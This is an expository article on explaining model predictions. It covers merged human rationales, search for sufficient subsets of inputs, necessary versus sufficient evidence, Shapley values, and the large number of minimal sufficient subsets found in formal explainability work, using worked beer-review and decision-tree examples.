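Most benchmarks need one reference per text, so researchers have to merge annotations that disagree. One of the reviews used by Sullivan and colleagues shows how much the reference depends on the merging method. The review is 63 words long and calls the film the "worst movie I have seen" and "so bad". Eighteen people annotated it using the same instructions and the dragging tool.

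| Rule for merging | Words kept |
|---|---|
| Union: anyone marked it | All 63 |
| At least half marked it | "worst movie I have seen", "so bad" |
| Intersection: everyone marked it | "worst" |

The union of the annotators' marks grows as annotators are added, so it keeps careless or eccentric marks along with evidence that others missed. Here it is useless, because each word was marked by at least one person. The intersection can only shrink as annotators are added, and it may end up empty. If one person marks "smell is lovely" in the beer review and another marks "caramel and toasted bread", each has given enough evidence for the label, but they have marked no words in common.

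Majority voting works well for this film review, but because it treats each word as a separate decision, it can produce a selection that no annotator made, or remove a word that changes the meaning of the rest. Sen, Samory and colleagues give a related example in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*. If a person marks "not", "too" and "bad" in the sentence "He's not too bad", a method that returns "not bad" gets the same standard overlap score as one that returns "too bad", even though only "not bad" preserves the positive meaning.

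### What the marks are good for

Human rationales are still useful because people can state which evidence *ought* to count. Sen and colleagues discuss the sentence "women are terrible drivers". A rationale for labelling it sexist should include "women" as well as "terrible drivers", since the sexism lies in the generalisation about women. If a classifier relies on "terrible" alone, comparing that word with the words a person marked will show that the classifier ignored the generalisation, even if its label is correct. This comparison doesn't depend on how the annotator reached her own judgement.

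Judging a model's explanations against human rationales depends on people knowing what should count. Tan contrasts tasks in which models imitate human judgements with tasks in which they predict outcomes in the world, such as how popular a message will become. In the second kind, a model might find a real pattern that people don't know about, and a poor match with their highlights would then not be a fault in the model.

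Disagreement is also often partial. All 18 people marked "worst" in the film review and 16 marked "bad", while most of the opening words got only one or two marks. Group totals are much more stable than individual marks. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people highlighted each word under each of their six sets of instructions. With 18 people per set, the counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.95, but with three people the average correlations were only 0.56 to 0.65. A small team of annotators can therefore produce a fairly arbitrary reference even when a larger group would show a clear pattern. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that models should learn from the distribution of people's marks, which would preserve the difference between a word that everyone chose and one that half chose.

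The assumption of a canonical explanation includes the premise that a model's explanation matches the reason a competent person would give. That premise fails if it requires a single human answer, because competent people can agree on the label, follow the same instructions and still highlight different words. A weaker, more reasonable requirement is that an extracted rationale match one of the answers competent people would accept. Chiang and Lee's scoring comes close to this, since it compares each extraction with the annotator's highlights it matches best. With enough annotators, "smell is lovely" and "caramel and toasted bread" could both get full marks for the beer review, while "amber" would still get none.

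## Finding the parts of an input that are enough for a prediction

People can say which words support a label, but it takes an experiment on a model to find out which words are enough for its prediction. Those words are the prediction's *effective support*: the parts of the input that preserve the prediction under a stated test. The test has four ingredients: the model f, which turns an input into a score; the input x; a masking rule, which specifies what replaces the missing parts; and a threshold τ that the score must reach. If x_S stands for the input with everything outside the subset S masked, then S is sufficient when

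f(x_S) ≥ τ

The definition involves only inputs and outputs, so anyone who can run the model can check a claim that certain words are sufficient. The claim is incomplete without the masking rule and the threshold, because the result can depend on either one.

### A search for sufficient subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, built a search on this definition. It needs no extra training and works on any model that researchers can run. They wanted it to return a collection of subsets, with no parts in common, that meets three criteria:

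- Each subset is sufficient on its own.
- No smaller subset inside it is sufficient.
- With the whole collection masked, the rest of the input no longer reaches the threshold.

Testing every subset would take far too long, so the search approximates these criteria:

1. Mask each visible part in turn, run the model, and permanently mask the part whose absence leaves the score highest. Repeat until nothing is visible, keeping a record of the order.
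2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the parts in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The restored parts form the first subset.
3. Mask that subset for good. If the rest of the input still reaches the threshold, return to step 1 with the rest. Otherwise stop.

Suppose a model awards points to words in the amber ale review: 6 for "lovely", 3 for "caramel", 2 for "toasted", 1 for "amber" and −1 for "watery". "Caramel" and "toasted" earn 2 extra points if both are visible. Masked words and all other words earn nothing, and the model predicts "good aroma" at 6 points or more. The full review scores 13. Leaving out the words that never matter, the first pass goes like this:

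| Round | Visible words | Score after masking each one | Word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lovely, caramel, toasted, amber, watery | 7, 8, 9, 12, 14 | watery |
| 2 | lovely, caramel, toasted, amber | 8, 9, 10, 13 | amber |
| 3 | lovely, caramel, toasted | 7, 8, 9 | toasted |
| 4 | lovely, caramel | 3, 6 | caramel |
| 5 | lovely | 0 | lovely |

The search removed "lovely" last, so it restores that word first. "Lovely" scores 6 on its own, which is enough to make it the first subset. The other four words score 7 together, so the search runs again on them. This time it restores "caramel", which scores 3, then "toasted", which brings the total to 7, and it returns the pair as the second subset. "Amber" and "watery" score 0 together, so the search stops.

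Step 1 continues until everything is masked because a score can fall below the threshold and later recover. Carter and colleagues show this with an image of a handwritten 9. If the search had stopped at the first drop, it would have returned far more pixels than the classifier needed.

For an input with *p* parts, the first pass takes p(p + 1)/2 runs of the model. That is 15 runs for these five words and 10,585 for a 145-word review. The number of runs needed to find *k* subsets grows roughly with p²k.

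### What the search guarantees

Carter and colleagues prove two propositions about the output. The first is that masking any single part of a returned subset takes it below the threshold. This is weaker than the second criterion because, if parts interfere with each other, removing two at once might still leave a sufficient subset.

By the proposition, the returned subset is also the smallest sufficient subset that the backward pass visited, but the pass visits very few subsets. With a bonus of 5 points instead of 2, the search would mask "lovely" in the third round and return "caramel" and "toasted" first.

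The second proposition is that masking the entire collection takes the input below the threshold, unless the collection already covers the whole input. A sufficient subset can still lie outside the collection if some parts count against the prediction, though Carter and colleagues describe the collection as complete. Suppose "watery" lowers the score by 3 points instead of 1. Once the search has masked "lovely", the remaining words score only 5, so the search stops. But "caramel" and "toasted" would score 7 by themselves. The search misses them because it tests them alongside "watery".

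The search leaves subsets out by design in two other cases. It ignores subsets that overlap with one it has already found, which keeps the collection short. It also returns nothing if the fully masked input already reaches the threshold. Carter and colleagues regard such a prediction as a default that is hard to attribute to any particular part of the input.

### Reviews, DNA and digits

Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order, to predict aroma ratings between 0 and 1 from beer reviews. They searched reviews that scored at least 0.85 for subsets of words that were enough for the prediction. The median subset contained 3.9% of the review's words, and the longest 17.3%. Typical subsets were "creme brulee brulee" and "mango pineapple incredible". Most reviews had only one or two subsets.

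They also ranked the words by integrated gradients and restored them in that order until the score reached 0.85. This took a median of 7.7% of the words and a maximum of 89.7%. The comparison favours a search designed to find short sufficient subsets, but it shows that ranking words by importance is a poor way to find which words are enough together.

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA at characteristic short patterns. Biologists have catalogued these patterns, so Carter and colleagues could check the results of their DNA experiment against an outside reference. They trained a separate network on each of 422 datasets, each for one transcription factor, to predict whether the protein would bind to a sequence of 101 bases. They searched the sequences with the top 10% of predictions and generally found one subset per sequence. These subsets matched the catalogued patterns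 significantly better than the rationales from any other method they tried.

This is about as close as these experiments come to a single correct explanation. However, the catalogue describes how proteins bind, so it can confirm what a network used only if the network learned the biology. Carter and colleagues argue that the network must have learned it to predict so accurately. But in their other experiments, equally accurate models relied on different evidence, which gives reason to doubt that argument.

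One of these compared two classifiers of handwritten digits. The first, a convolutional network that detects small local patterns, got 99.1% of test images right. The second, a simpler network that takes in all the pixels at once, got 98.3%. For images of a 4, the first network's subsets were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while the second network's subsets were pixels spread across it. A subset from one network typically wasn't enough for the other to recognise the digit.

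The beer reviews gave the same result. A convolutional network predicted aroma ratings about as well as the LSTM, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.76 with the real ratings. But "delicious", "very nice" and "wow" were each sufficient only for the convolutional network, which was apparently worse at distinguishing praise for smell from praise for taste. A subset that is sufficient for one model may therefore not be sufficient for another, even when both give the same answer.

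### How the test changes the answer

Even for one model and one review, the result depends on what counts as keeping the prediction. Here is what the search returns for the amber ale review under four tests:

| Test | Subsets returned |
|---|---|
| At least 6 points | "lovely"; "caramel" + "toasted" |
| At least 7 points | "lovely" + "caramel" |
| Within 1 point of the full score | "lovely" + "caramel" + "toasted" |
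| At least 6 points, masking whole sentences | the sentence about the smell |

Raising the threshold by one point merges words from two separate explanations into one. If the selected words must keep nearly the same score, instead of just the same label, the explanation includes all three words. If the units are sentences instead of words, there is only one explanation, because the alternatives were in the same sentence.

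The choice of what replaces a masked word also matters. Carter and colleagues used the average of all the network's word vectors. To check this choice, they ran 10,000 trials in which they replaced one random word in a review, comparing the average vector with words drawn at random from other reviews. Both left the prediction unchanged on average, with similar variation. Using zeros or a padding symbol, or deleting the word, changed predictions more, so they concluded that these options were less neutral. But the check replaced only one word at a time, while the search masks nearly the whole review. The average vector might still distort the prediction when it replaces 140 words.

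In images, the value used to replace missing pixels can itself be evidence for a prediction. Pictures of digits usually have a black background, so replacing missing pixels with zeros makes them black. The gap at the top of a 4, which distinguishes it from a 9, then appears even if the subset includes none of the gap's pixels. If the missing pixels are replaced with grey, the subset may need to include some of the black pixels in the gap.

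Random replacement turns sufficiency into a matter of probability. Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, keep the subset S fixed, draw the other parts from a distribution, and call S sufficient if

Pr[label of z = label of x | z_S = x_S] ≥ δ

where z is the input with its random replacements and δ is the required probability. Suppose that random words in the rest of the ale review add nothing in 70% of draws and cost one point in the other 30%. "Lovely" then passes if δ is 0.7 and fails if it is 0.9. "Lovely" and "amber" together pass in every draw, because "amber" provides a point to spare. The stricter test therefore admits a colour into the explanation of an aroma score.

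With language models, researchers must also choose what counts as the prediction and how to divide the input into units. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the prediction could be the score of a single token (a word or part of one), the probability of a whole passage, or whether the answer is correct. The units could be anything from tokens to entire documents. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) considers only unbroken stretches at the end of a text and looks for the shortest one from which a model predicts the next token correctly and confidently. There is at most one such stretch per prediction, but if the model needs a name from 500 words earlier, the stretch also includes everything in between.

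### Inputs unlike anything in training

Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for a review with 96% of its words blanked out. The model's score may reflect how unusual the input is as much as the words that remain, so a useless subset of words could look sufficient, or a good one inadequate. Bassan and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of methods that explain a model after training.

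Carter, Jain and colleagues, who designed the search, ran into the problem when they applied it to photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020). They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as ship and bird. On average, classifiers needed less than 5% of a picture's pixels to name the class with 99% confidence. These scattered pixels looked like nonsense to people. Four volunteers who saw 5% of the pixels in 100 pictures got 19.2% right, compared with about 94% for people who see the full pictures.

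Carter and colleagues say that a classifier *overinterprets* an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts that mean nothing to people. To find out whether such evidence was a real pattern in the data or an artifact of the classifier, they trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image and tested them on the selected 5% of each test image. As a control, they repeated this with random pixels.

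| Network | Trained and tested on full pictures | Trained on full, tested on selected 5% | Trained on full, tested on random 5% | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The new networks did almost as well as those given the whole pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain valid statistical signals, which a classifier can learn and apply to new pictures from the same source. They compare this to a cancer detector that had learned to rely on rulers. Rulers appeared in photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer, so they predicted the diagnosis in that dataset. An explanation method that left out such a pattern because it looked unreasonable would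 conceal what the model used.

However, the choice of pixels may itself reveal the class. Even in the test pictures, the search chose pixels that preserved the class an earlier network had predicted from the full picture, so a new network could learn to infer that prediction from which pixels were kept. Random pixels can't reveal the class this way, yet networks trained on them still got at least half the pictures right, five times the rate of guessing. Scattered pixels therefore do carry information about the class, but this doesn't establish that they carry enough for 92% accuracy without the added information from how they were selected.

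The random pixels also support the objection about unfamiliar inputs. Networks trained on full pictures did no better than guessing on them, although the information was there for other networks to use. When a subset fails the test, the model may simply be unable to use the information in that form. (*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applies a similar control to the internal components of language models, where sets of 2 to 21 could reproduce a prediction but random sets of the same size never did.)

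Subsets transferred poorly between the original networks. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same pictures from a different random starting point, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. The search method also affected which pixels were selected. ResNet20's pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the picture because of how the search broke ties. They were still sufficient for the prediction, but their position is weak evidence of which parts of the full picture the network used.

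On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a faster version of the search showed that the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. The selected pixels for a pizza showed the edge of the plate and the table, and those for a giant panda included bamboo. Retraining on selected pixels, this time 10% of each picture, gave 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full pictures.

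Small subsets may be a warning sign. On CIFAR-10, they were smaller for pictures the networks misclassified than for those they classified correctly. When Carter and colleagues randomly blanked out a fifth of the pixels during training and testing, the subsets grew. Accuracy rose by five to six percentage points on distorted pictures but fell by one to three points on ordinary ones.

### Teaching a model to read incomplete text

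Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, dealt with unfamiliar inputs by changing the model. They worked with GPT-2, an early language model that predicts each word from the words before it. For each prediction, they looked for the smallest set of earlier words that would be enough for the model to make the same first choice.

Their algorithm, *greedy rationalization*, adds words instead of removing them. At each step it tries every word not yet in the rationale and adds the one that most increases the probability of the predicted word. It stops when the predicted word becomes the model's most probable output. In their illustration, the model has predicted "bark" and the rationale so far contains only "dogs". Adding "hungry" would give "bark" a probability of 0.13, while adding "loud" would give it 0.41, so the algorithm adds "loud".

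Adding words is fast when a few words from a long text are enough, because the model processes only short inputs. Carter and colleagues prefer removal because it tests words together from the start. A search that adds words can't detect the bonus for having "caramel" and "toasted" together until it has added one of them. Greedy rationalization also never removes a word that later additions have made redundant, so its result is sufficient but not necessarily minimal.

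GPT-2 handles gaps badly because it had seen only unbroken text in training. If it sees nothing but the word "the" somewhere after the first position, its first choice for the next word is "the" again. In principle, a model should consider what the missing words might have been. If the second of three words is missing, the probability of the third is

p(y₃ | y₁) = Σₖ f(y₃ | y₁, y₂ = k) · f(y₂ = k | y₁)

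This weights the prediction for every possible second word k by how likely that word is, then adds up the results. With more than a few gaps, there are too many combinations to add up. Vafa and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-2, training it a little further on complete contexts half the time and on random subsets of words of varying size the other half, so it learned to predict directly from incomplete text.

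They tested the result on prompts containing a digression. In one, the narrator lands in Japan, mentions a dream about their grandmother, and then says they are staying in the capital. Before fine-tuning, greedy rationalization needed an average of 13.1 tokens to preserve the prediction, and 30% of its rationales avoided the digression entirely. After fine-tuning, it needed 7.1 tokens, and 43% avoided the digression. In 40 cases where they could also find the shortest possible rationale by exhaustive search, the greedy rationales were on average about 1.2 times as long as the shortest ones.

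Those 7.1 tokens explain the fine-tuned model. It predicts complete texts at least as well as the original, but similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models rely on the same words, as the two ResNet18 networks showed. Fine-tuning changes a model much less than retraining it from scratch, but the rationales may still be shorter either because the original needed the extra words only to handle strange inputs, or because the fine-tuned model learned to predict from fewer words.

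This isn't a problem for someone who plans to use the fine-tuned model, because the explanation describes the model they will use. Someone investigating a model already in service can't switch to the fine-tuned one. They can check whether the short rationale also preserves the original model's prediction, but only by giving that model the kind of input it handles badly.

Bassan and colleagues change the model further by training a network both to predict the next step in a business process, such as a loan application, and to mark the parts of the record that are enough for the prediction. Training penalises the network if random changes to the other parts alter its prediction, and if it marks too much. As with UNIREX, the marked parts are enough for the prediction partly because the network was trained to make them so.

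### Enough or indispensable

A subset is *necessary* if the model no longer makes the prediction without it. In the worked example, "lovely" is enough for a good aroma score but not necessary, since the other words still score 7. The smallest necessary subsets are "lovely" with "caramel", whose removal leaves 2 points, and "lovely" with "toasted", whose removal leaves 3. Removing either pair takes away one sufficient subset, "lovely", and breaks up the other, "caramel" with "toasted".

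*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two ideas. It calls a subset sufficient if the model's output on it alone is close to its output on the full input. It calls a subset necessary if removing it brings the output close to a baseline, the average output when the model has no information about this input. The method then looks for a subset, up to a chosen size, that minimizes

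α · |f(x) − f(x_S)| + (1 − α) · |f(x without S) − f(baseline)|

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much sufficiency matters relative to necessity. In the ale example, the full score is 13 and the baseline is 0. With α at 0.5, the results are:

| Subset | Distance from full score, subset alone | Distance from baseline, subset removed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| caramel, toasted | 6 | 6 | 6 |
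| lovely, caramel | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| lovely, caramel, toasted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the size limit allows three words, the best answer is all three together. With a limit of two, the best answer is "lovely" and "caramel", which mixes words from the two original explanations.

The difference between sufficient and necessary subsets matters in medicine. The 2024 researchers examined a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they show, the sufficient subsets covered one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, because one was enough for the prediction. The necessary subsets included at least part of every area. A doctor who took the sufficient subset for a full list of the network's evidence would miss some of the bleeding. In one scan, masking the necessary subset lowered the output to about 0.64, the same as for an average image. Masking a subset that is necessary in this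 sense removes the evidence specific to the scan but may not change the label.

Whether a part of the input is necessary also depends on what replaces it. For a network that detects smiles, the mouth was sufficient. But when the researchers removed the mouth and had an image generator fill the gap, it consistently drew another smile, because the eyes and dimples suggested one. The mouth was therefore not necessary. When they removed the eyes and dimples as well, half of the generated faces had no smile. Covering the mouth with a plain grey patch instead could have given a different answer.

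Researchers now apply both tests to large language models, sometimes with units larger than words. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) looks for a small set of worked examples that is enough for a model to answer the remaining examples correctly. Because the set is chosen to produce correct answers, it shows what helps the model but doesn't explain a particular prediction.

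*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests the explanations that language models give for their own outputs. The model names three input features as the most influential. A feature's necessity score measures how often the output changes when the researchers change only that feature. Its sufficiency score measures how often the output stays the same when they keep that feature and remove the other information they can vary. They compare both scores with the model's own ranking and check whether features it left out score higher than those it named. They don't claim to recover the model's internal reasoning.

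Testing features one at a time can miss those that work together. In the ale review, masking any single word leaves the prediction unchanged, so every word gets a necessity score of zero. Only "lovely" is sufficient alone, so "caramel" and "toasted" would score zero on both measures, even though the two together are enough for the prediction.

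## Why a prediction can have several minimal sufficient subsets

The ale review's good aroma score had two minimal sufficient subsets with no words in common. Minimal sufficient subsets can also overlap, which makes some of them easier to miss. The clearest examples come from models simple enough to write out in full, because a surprising result then can't come from a wrong guess about how the model works.

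Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, wrote several such models by hand. One of them rates the taste of a beer from −1 to 1. It scores "good" and "refreshing" at 0.6 each, "amazing" at 1 and "horrible" at −1. It attaches each of these words to the nearest word for an aspect of the beer, such as "tastes" or "smell". If several positive words attach to taste, only the strongest counts. It treats masked words as neutral.

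The review "Tastes good, refreshing" scores 0.6. With only three words, it is easy to try every subset:

| Visible words | Taste score |
|---|---|
| None, or any single word | 0 |
| "good", "refreshing" | 0 |
| "Tastes", "good" | 0.6 |
| "Tastes", "refreshing" | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.6 |

The adjectives score nothing by themselves because there is no aspect for them to describe. The minimal sufficient subsets are therefore "Tastes" with "good" and "Tastes" with "refreshing". Their intersection is "Tastes", and their union is the whole review. The minimal deletions that change the score are "Tastes" alone and both adjectives together.

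A method that returns only subsets with no words in common, like Carter and colleagues' search, reports just one of the two. Masking either adjective leaves the score at 0.6, so a tie-break decides which is masked first. If the search masks "refreshing" first, it returns "Tastes" and "good", then permanently masks both. "Refreshing" scores 0 without "Tastes", so the search stops. A reader of the output would reasonably but wrongly conclude that "good" was necessary for the prediction and "refreshing" was irrelevant.

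### Sharing out the credit

Many explanation methods give every word a share of the score instead of selecting a subset. The best-known shares are *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain fairly among the players who produced it. To calculate them, add the words in every possible order, note how much each word raises the score when it arrives, and take the average. Three words have six orders:

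| Order | Word that raises the score from 0 to 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Tastes, good, refreshing | good |
| Tastes, refreshing, good | refreshing |
| good, Tastes, refreshing | Tastes |
| good, refreshing, Tastes | Tastes |
| refreshing, Tastes, good | Tastes |
| refreshing, good, Tastes | Tastes |

"Tastes" raises the score in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 4/6 × 0.6 = 0.4. Each adjective raises the score in one order, so its value is 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.1. The three values add up to the full score.

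The equal shares for the adjectives make sense, but they don't show that either adjective is enough. Another model could simply add 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each adjective. Its Shapley values for this review would also be 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, but its score would reach 0.6 only with all three words, so its prediction would have only one minimal sufficient subset. As Camburu and colleagues point out, Shapley values alone can't distinguish words that a model needs together from words that can replace each other.

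### When the two methods rank words differently

Another of their models rates a film from its review. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9.

The only minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good" together. The Shapley values are about 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very", so "nice" gets three times as much credit as "very" although it isn't in the subset. This credit comes from the orders in which "nice" is added before "very" and "good" are both present. In three of the six orders, adding "nice" raises the score by 0.7.

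Camburu and colleagues consider both explanations ground truth. The case for the subset is that the model returned 0.9 because it found "very good", without needing to check for "nice". The case for the Shapley ranking is that without "good", the model would still return 0.7 because of "nice", while "very" would contribute nothing. In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) calls the first kind of explanation *pointwise* and the second *neighbourhood*, and says that which one to prefer is subjective.

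One reply is that the two explanations don't compete because they are answers to different questions. This works well for the film review. "Very" matters more when a single word is deleted, because deleting it lowers the score to 0.7 while deleting "nice" changes nothing. "Nice" matters more when each word is scored alone, because it scores 0.7 and "very" scores 0. Anyone can check both results by running the model. Only the choice of question is left to preference, and a person's purpose often decides it. An editor who wants to shorten the review without changing its score needs the subset, while someone who wants to know how the model scores incomplete reviews needs to know about "nice".

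People's intuitions don't show that one question is the right one. Camburu and colleagues discuss a user study by Lundberg and Lee, who popularised Shapley values in machine learning. Participants read about three people who scored 5, 4 and 0 and earned money according to the highest score. All the participants assigned credit of 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. But Lundberg and Lee didn't report how many people took part or what instructions they received, and a story about earning money encourages people to think about fair shares. If participants had instead been asked whose score was enough to earn the payment, the only minimal answer would have been the person who scored 5.

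Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, reject the idea that both rankings are acceptable. They argue that Shapley values are misleading because they can give more importance to an irrelevant feature than to a relevant one. An irrelevant feature, in their sense, is one that belongs to no minimal sufficient subset, such as "nice" in the film review. Their criticism is right if someone reads the ranking as a list of the words that produced the 0.9, but less convincing if the reader wants an average over incomplete versions of the review. Relevance in their sense also depends on the threshold. If a subset had to score only 0.7, "nice" alone would be a minimal sufficient subset.

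However, the reply about different questions doesn't help with the taste review, where the single question of which words are just enough to reach 0.6 has two correct answers.

### How fast the number grows

Suppose a model recommends a beer only if it finds praise for every aspect on a list, and a review praises each aspect twice. If the list has *k* aspects, each minimal sufficient subset contains one word from each of *k* pairs. There are two choices per pair, so the number of subsets is

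2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᵏ

Two aspects give 4 subsets, ten give 1,024, and twenty give 1,048,576, from a review with just 40 words of praise.

Ordinary models can also have this many. A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of questions, each of which depends on the previous answers. People often regard decision trees as easy to interpret because every input follows a single path. But Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, prove that the number of minimal sufficient subsets can grow exponentially with the number of features. With *n* yes-or-no features, there is a tree of depth log₂(n + 1) for which an input can have at least

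⌊(3/2)^((n+1)/2)⌋

minimal sufficient subsets, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 127 features, the tree never asks more than seven questions about an input, yet the formula gives more than 186 billion.

Their test of sufficiency is stricter than masking. A subset passes only if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. Research on *formal explainability*, which uses logic to prove such claims about a model, generally uses this definition. (Audemard and colleagues call these subsets "sufficient reasons" and reserve "minimal" for the smallest ones.)

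The large numbers aren't confined to specially designed trees. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient subsets under a trained tree. Reading one per second would take about 15,000 years, and some of them had little in common. Audemard and colleagues trained ten trees on each of 90 datasets and examined up to 100 inputs per tree. These are the medians for four of the datasets:

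| Dataset | Minimal sufficient subsets | Smallest sufficient subsets | Feature values in every minimal subset | Feature values in at least one | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 16 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 13 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 2 | 6 | 60 | 54 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 15,712 | 4 | 9 | 68 | 50 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 14,849,376 | 32 | 8 | 93.5 | 62 |

The number of minimal sufficient subsets varies widely between kinds of data and model. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) listed every such subset for models that combine many small trees. The average ranged from 1.8 per input on a lending dataset to 59.2 on one called German. Multiple subsets are therefore common, but a given prediction may well have only one.

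### How minimal changes determine the sufficient subsets

The last column of the table counts *minimal changes*. A minimal change is a set of features that can change the prediction if they take other values, when no smaller subset of them can. Minimal changes explain why the model didn't predict something else. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal sufficient subsets and the minimal changes determine each other.

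Minimal changes and minimal sufficient subsets are linked by *hitting sets*. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. In the taste review, where changing a word means masking it, the minimal changes are {Tastes} and {good, refreshing}. Any set that hits both must contain "Tastes" and at least one of the adjectives, so the minimal hitting sets are {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}, which are the two minimal sufficient subsets. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of those two subsets are the minimal changes, {Tastes} and {good, refreshing}.

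If you keep no words from one of the minimal changes, you have masked every word in that change, so the prediction changes. If you keep at least one word from every minimal change, you haven't masked any of them in full, so the prediction stays the same.

This argument assumes that masking more words never restores a prediction that masking has already changed. Marques-Silva and Huang note that the formal definition guarantees this, because if some values are enough to fix the prediction whatever the others are, they are still enough when more values are fixed. Masking with a neutral value gives no such guarantee. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models adds up the scores for different aspects of a beer, up to a limit of 1. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it computes 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. "Amazing" and "appearance" are a sufficient subset for this score,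 but deleting only "good", which is outside that subset, from the full review lowers the score to 0.4.

Where the duality holds, a short list of minimal changes can determine a huge number of minimal sufficient subsets. With *k* interchangeable pairs, there are 2ᵏ minimal sufficient subsets but only *k* minimal changes, each of which removes one whole pair. For the digits 3 and 8, the median number of minimal sufficient subsets per input is almost 15 million, but the median number of minimal changes is only 62. Audemard and colleagues show that the full list of minimal changes for a decision tree can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

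The list of minimal changes isn't always shorter than the list of minimal sufficient subsets. If a prediction needs both words from any one of *k* pairs, it has *k* minimal sufficient subsets and 2ᵏ minimal changes. Ignatiev and colleagues found that their combined trees had more changes than sufficient subsets on average in all six datasets, although the changes tended to involve fewer features.

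### Attempts to restore a single answer

Requiring an explanation to be minimal does not make it unique. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines an explanation as a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction, and says that minimality identifies "the inputs the model actually relies on". That description is fair if a prediction has only one minimal sufficient subset. In the taste review, it would be wrong to call either subset *the* inputs the model relies on, because the model treats "good" and "refreshing" exactly alike.

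Researchers have suggested several ways to choose or combine subsets, which we can compare using an example from Audemard and colleagues. Their decision tree identifies Cattleya orchids from four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth, in which new shoots grow from the base of old ones. A plant with all four features has two minimal sufficient subsets. The first is fragrant flowers and sympodial growth, and the second is one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth.

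| Proposal | "Tastes good, refreshing" | Orchid | *k* interchangeable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest subset | Two, tied | Fragrance and growth | 2ᵏ, all tied |
| Intersection | "Tastes" | Growth | Nothing |
| Union | All three words | All four features | All 2k words |
| Share of subsets that contain each part | 1 for "Tastes", ½ for each adjective | 1 for growth, ½ for the rest | ½ for every word |

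*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) looks for the smallest subset, to give the shortest possible justification. This gives one answer for the orchid but not for the other two cases. Even for the orchid, the tree would still classify the plant the same way if it lost its scent, and someone who saw only the shorter explanation wouldn't know that. In a decision tree, deleting features one at a time quickly gives a minimal subset, but finding a smallest one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every tree. *ExplAIner* (2026), a language for asking questions about classifiers, defines minimal and smallest subsets separately so that users can specify which they mean.

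The intersection of the minimal sufficient subsets contains the features that no sufficient subset can leave out. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that these are exactly the features that can change the prediction when changed alone, so testing one feature at a time is enough to find them. But the intersection is often not sufficient itself. "Tastes" scores 0 alone, and with interchangeable pairs the intersection is empty even though some words do matter.

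The union of the minimal sufficient subsets includes every word that belongs to at least one of them, but it is the same whether the model needs "good" and "refreshing" together or only one of them. It is more useful for ruling out features, because a feature outside the union belongs to no minimal sufficient subset. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient subset exactly when it belongs to some minimal change, so the minimal changes have the same union.

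Reporting both the intersection and the union of the minimal sufficient subsets conveys more than reporting either one alone. For one digit with 19,115,685 such subsets, Audemard and colleagues found 6 feature values in all of them and 94 in at least one. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) studies the same two summaries in logical abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation.

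Averages keep some of the detail that the union loses. Audemard and colleagues calculate the share of minimal sufficient subsets that contain each feature value and display the results as a heat map. In the taste review, "Tastes" is twice as important as "good" by this measure and four times as important by Shapley values. The two averages count different things, so there is no single correct one. Neither shows which parts belong to the same subset. If the minimal sufficient subsets for four words a, b, c and d are {a, b} and {c, d}, each word appears in half of them. The same is true if the subsets are {a, c} and {b, d}, so the heat maps would be identical.

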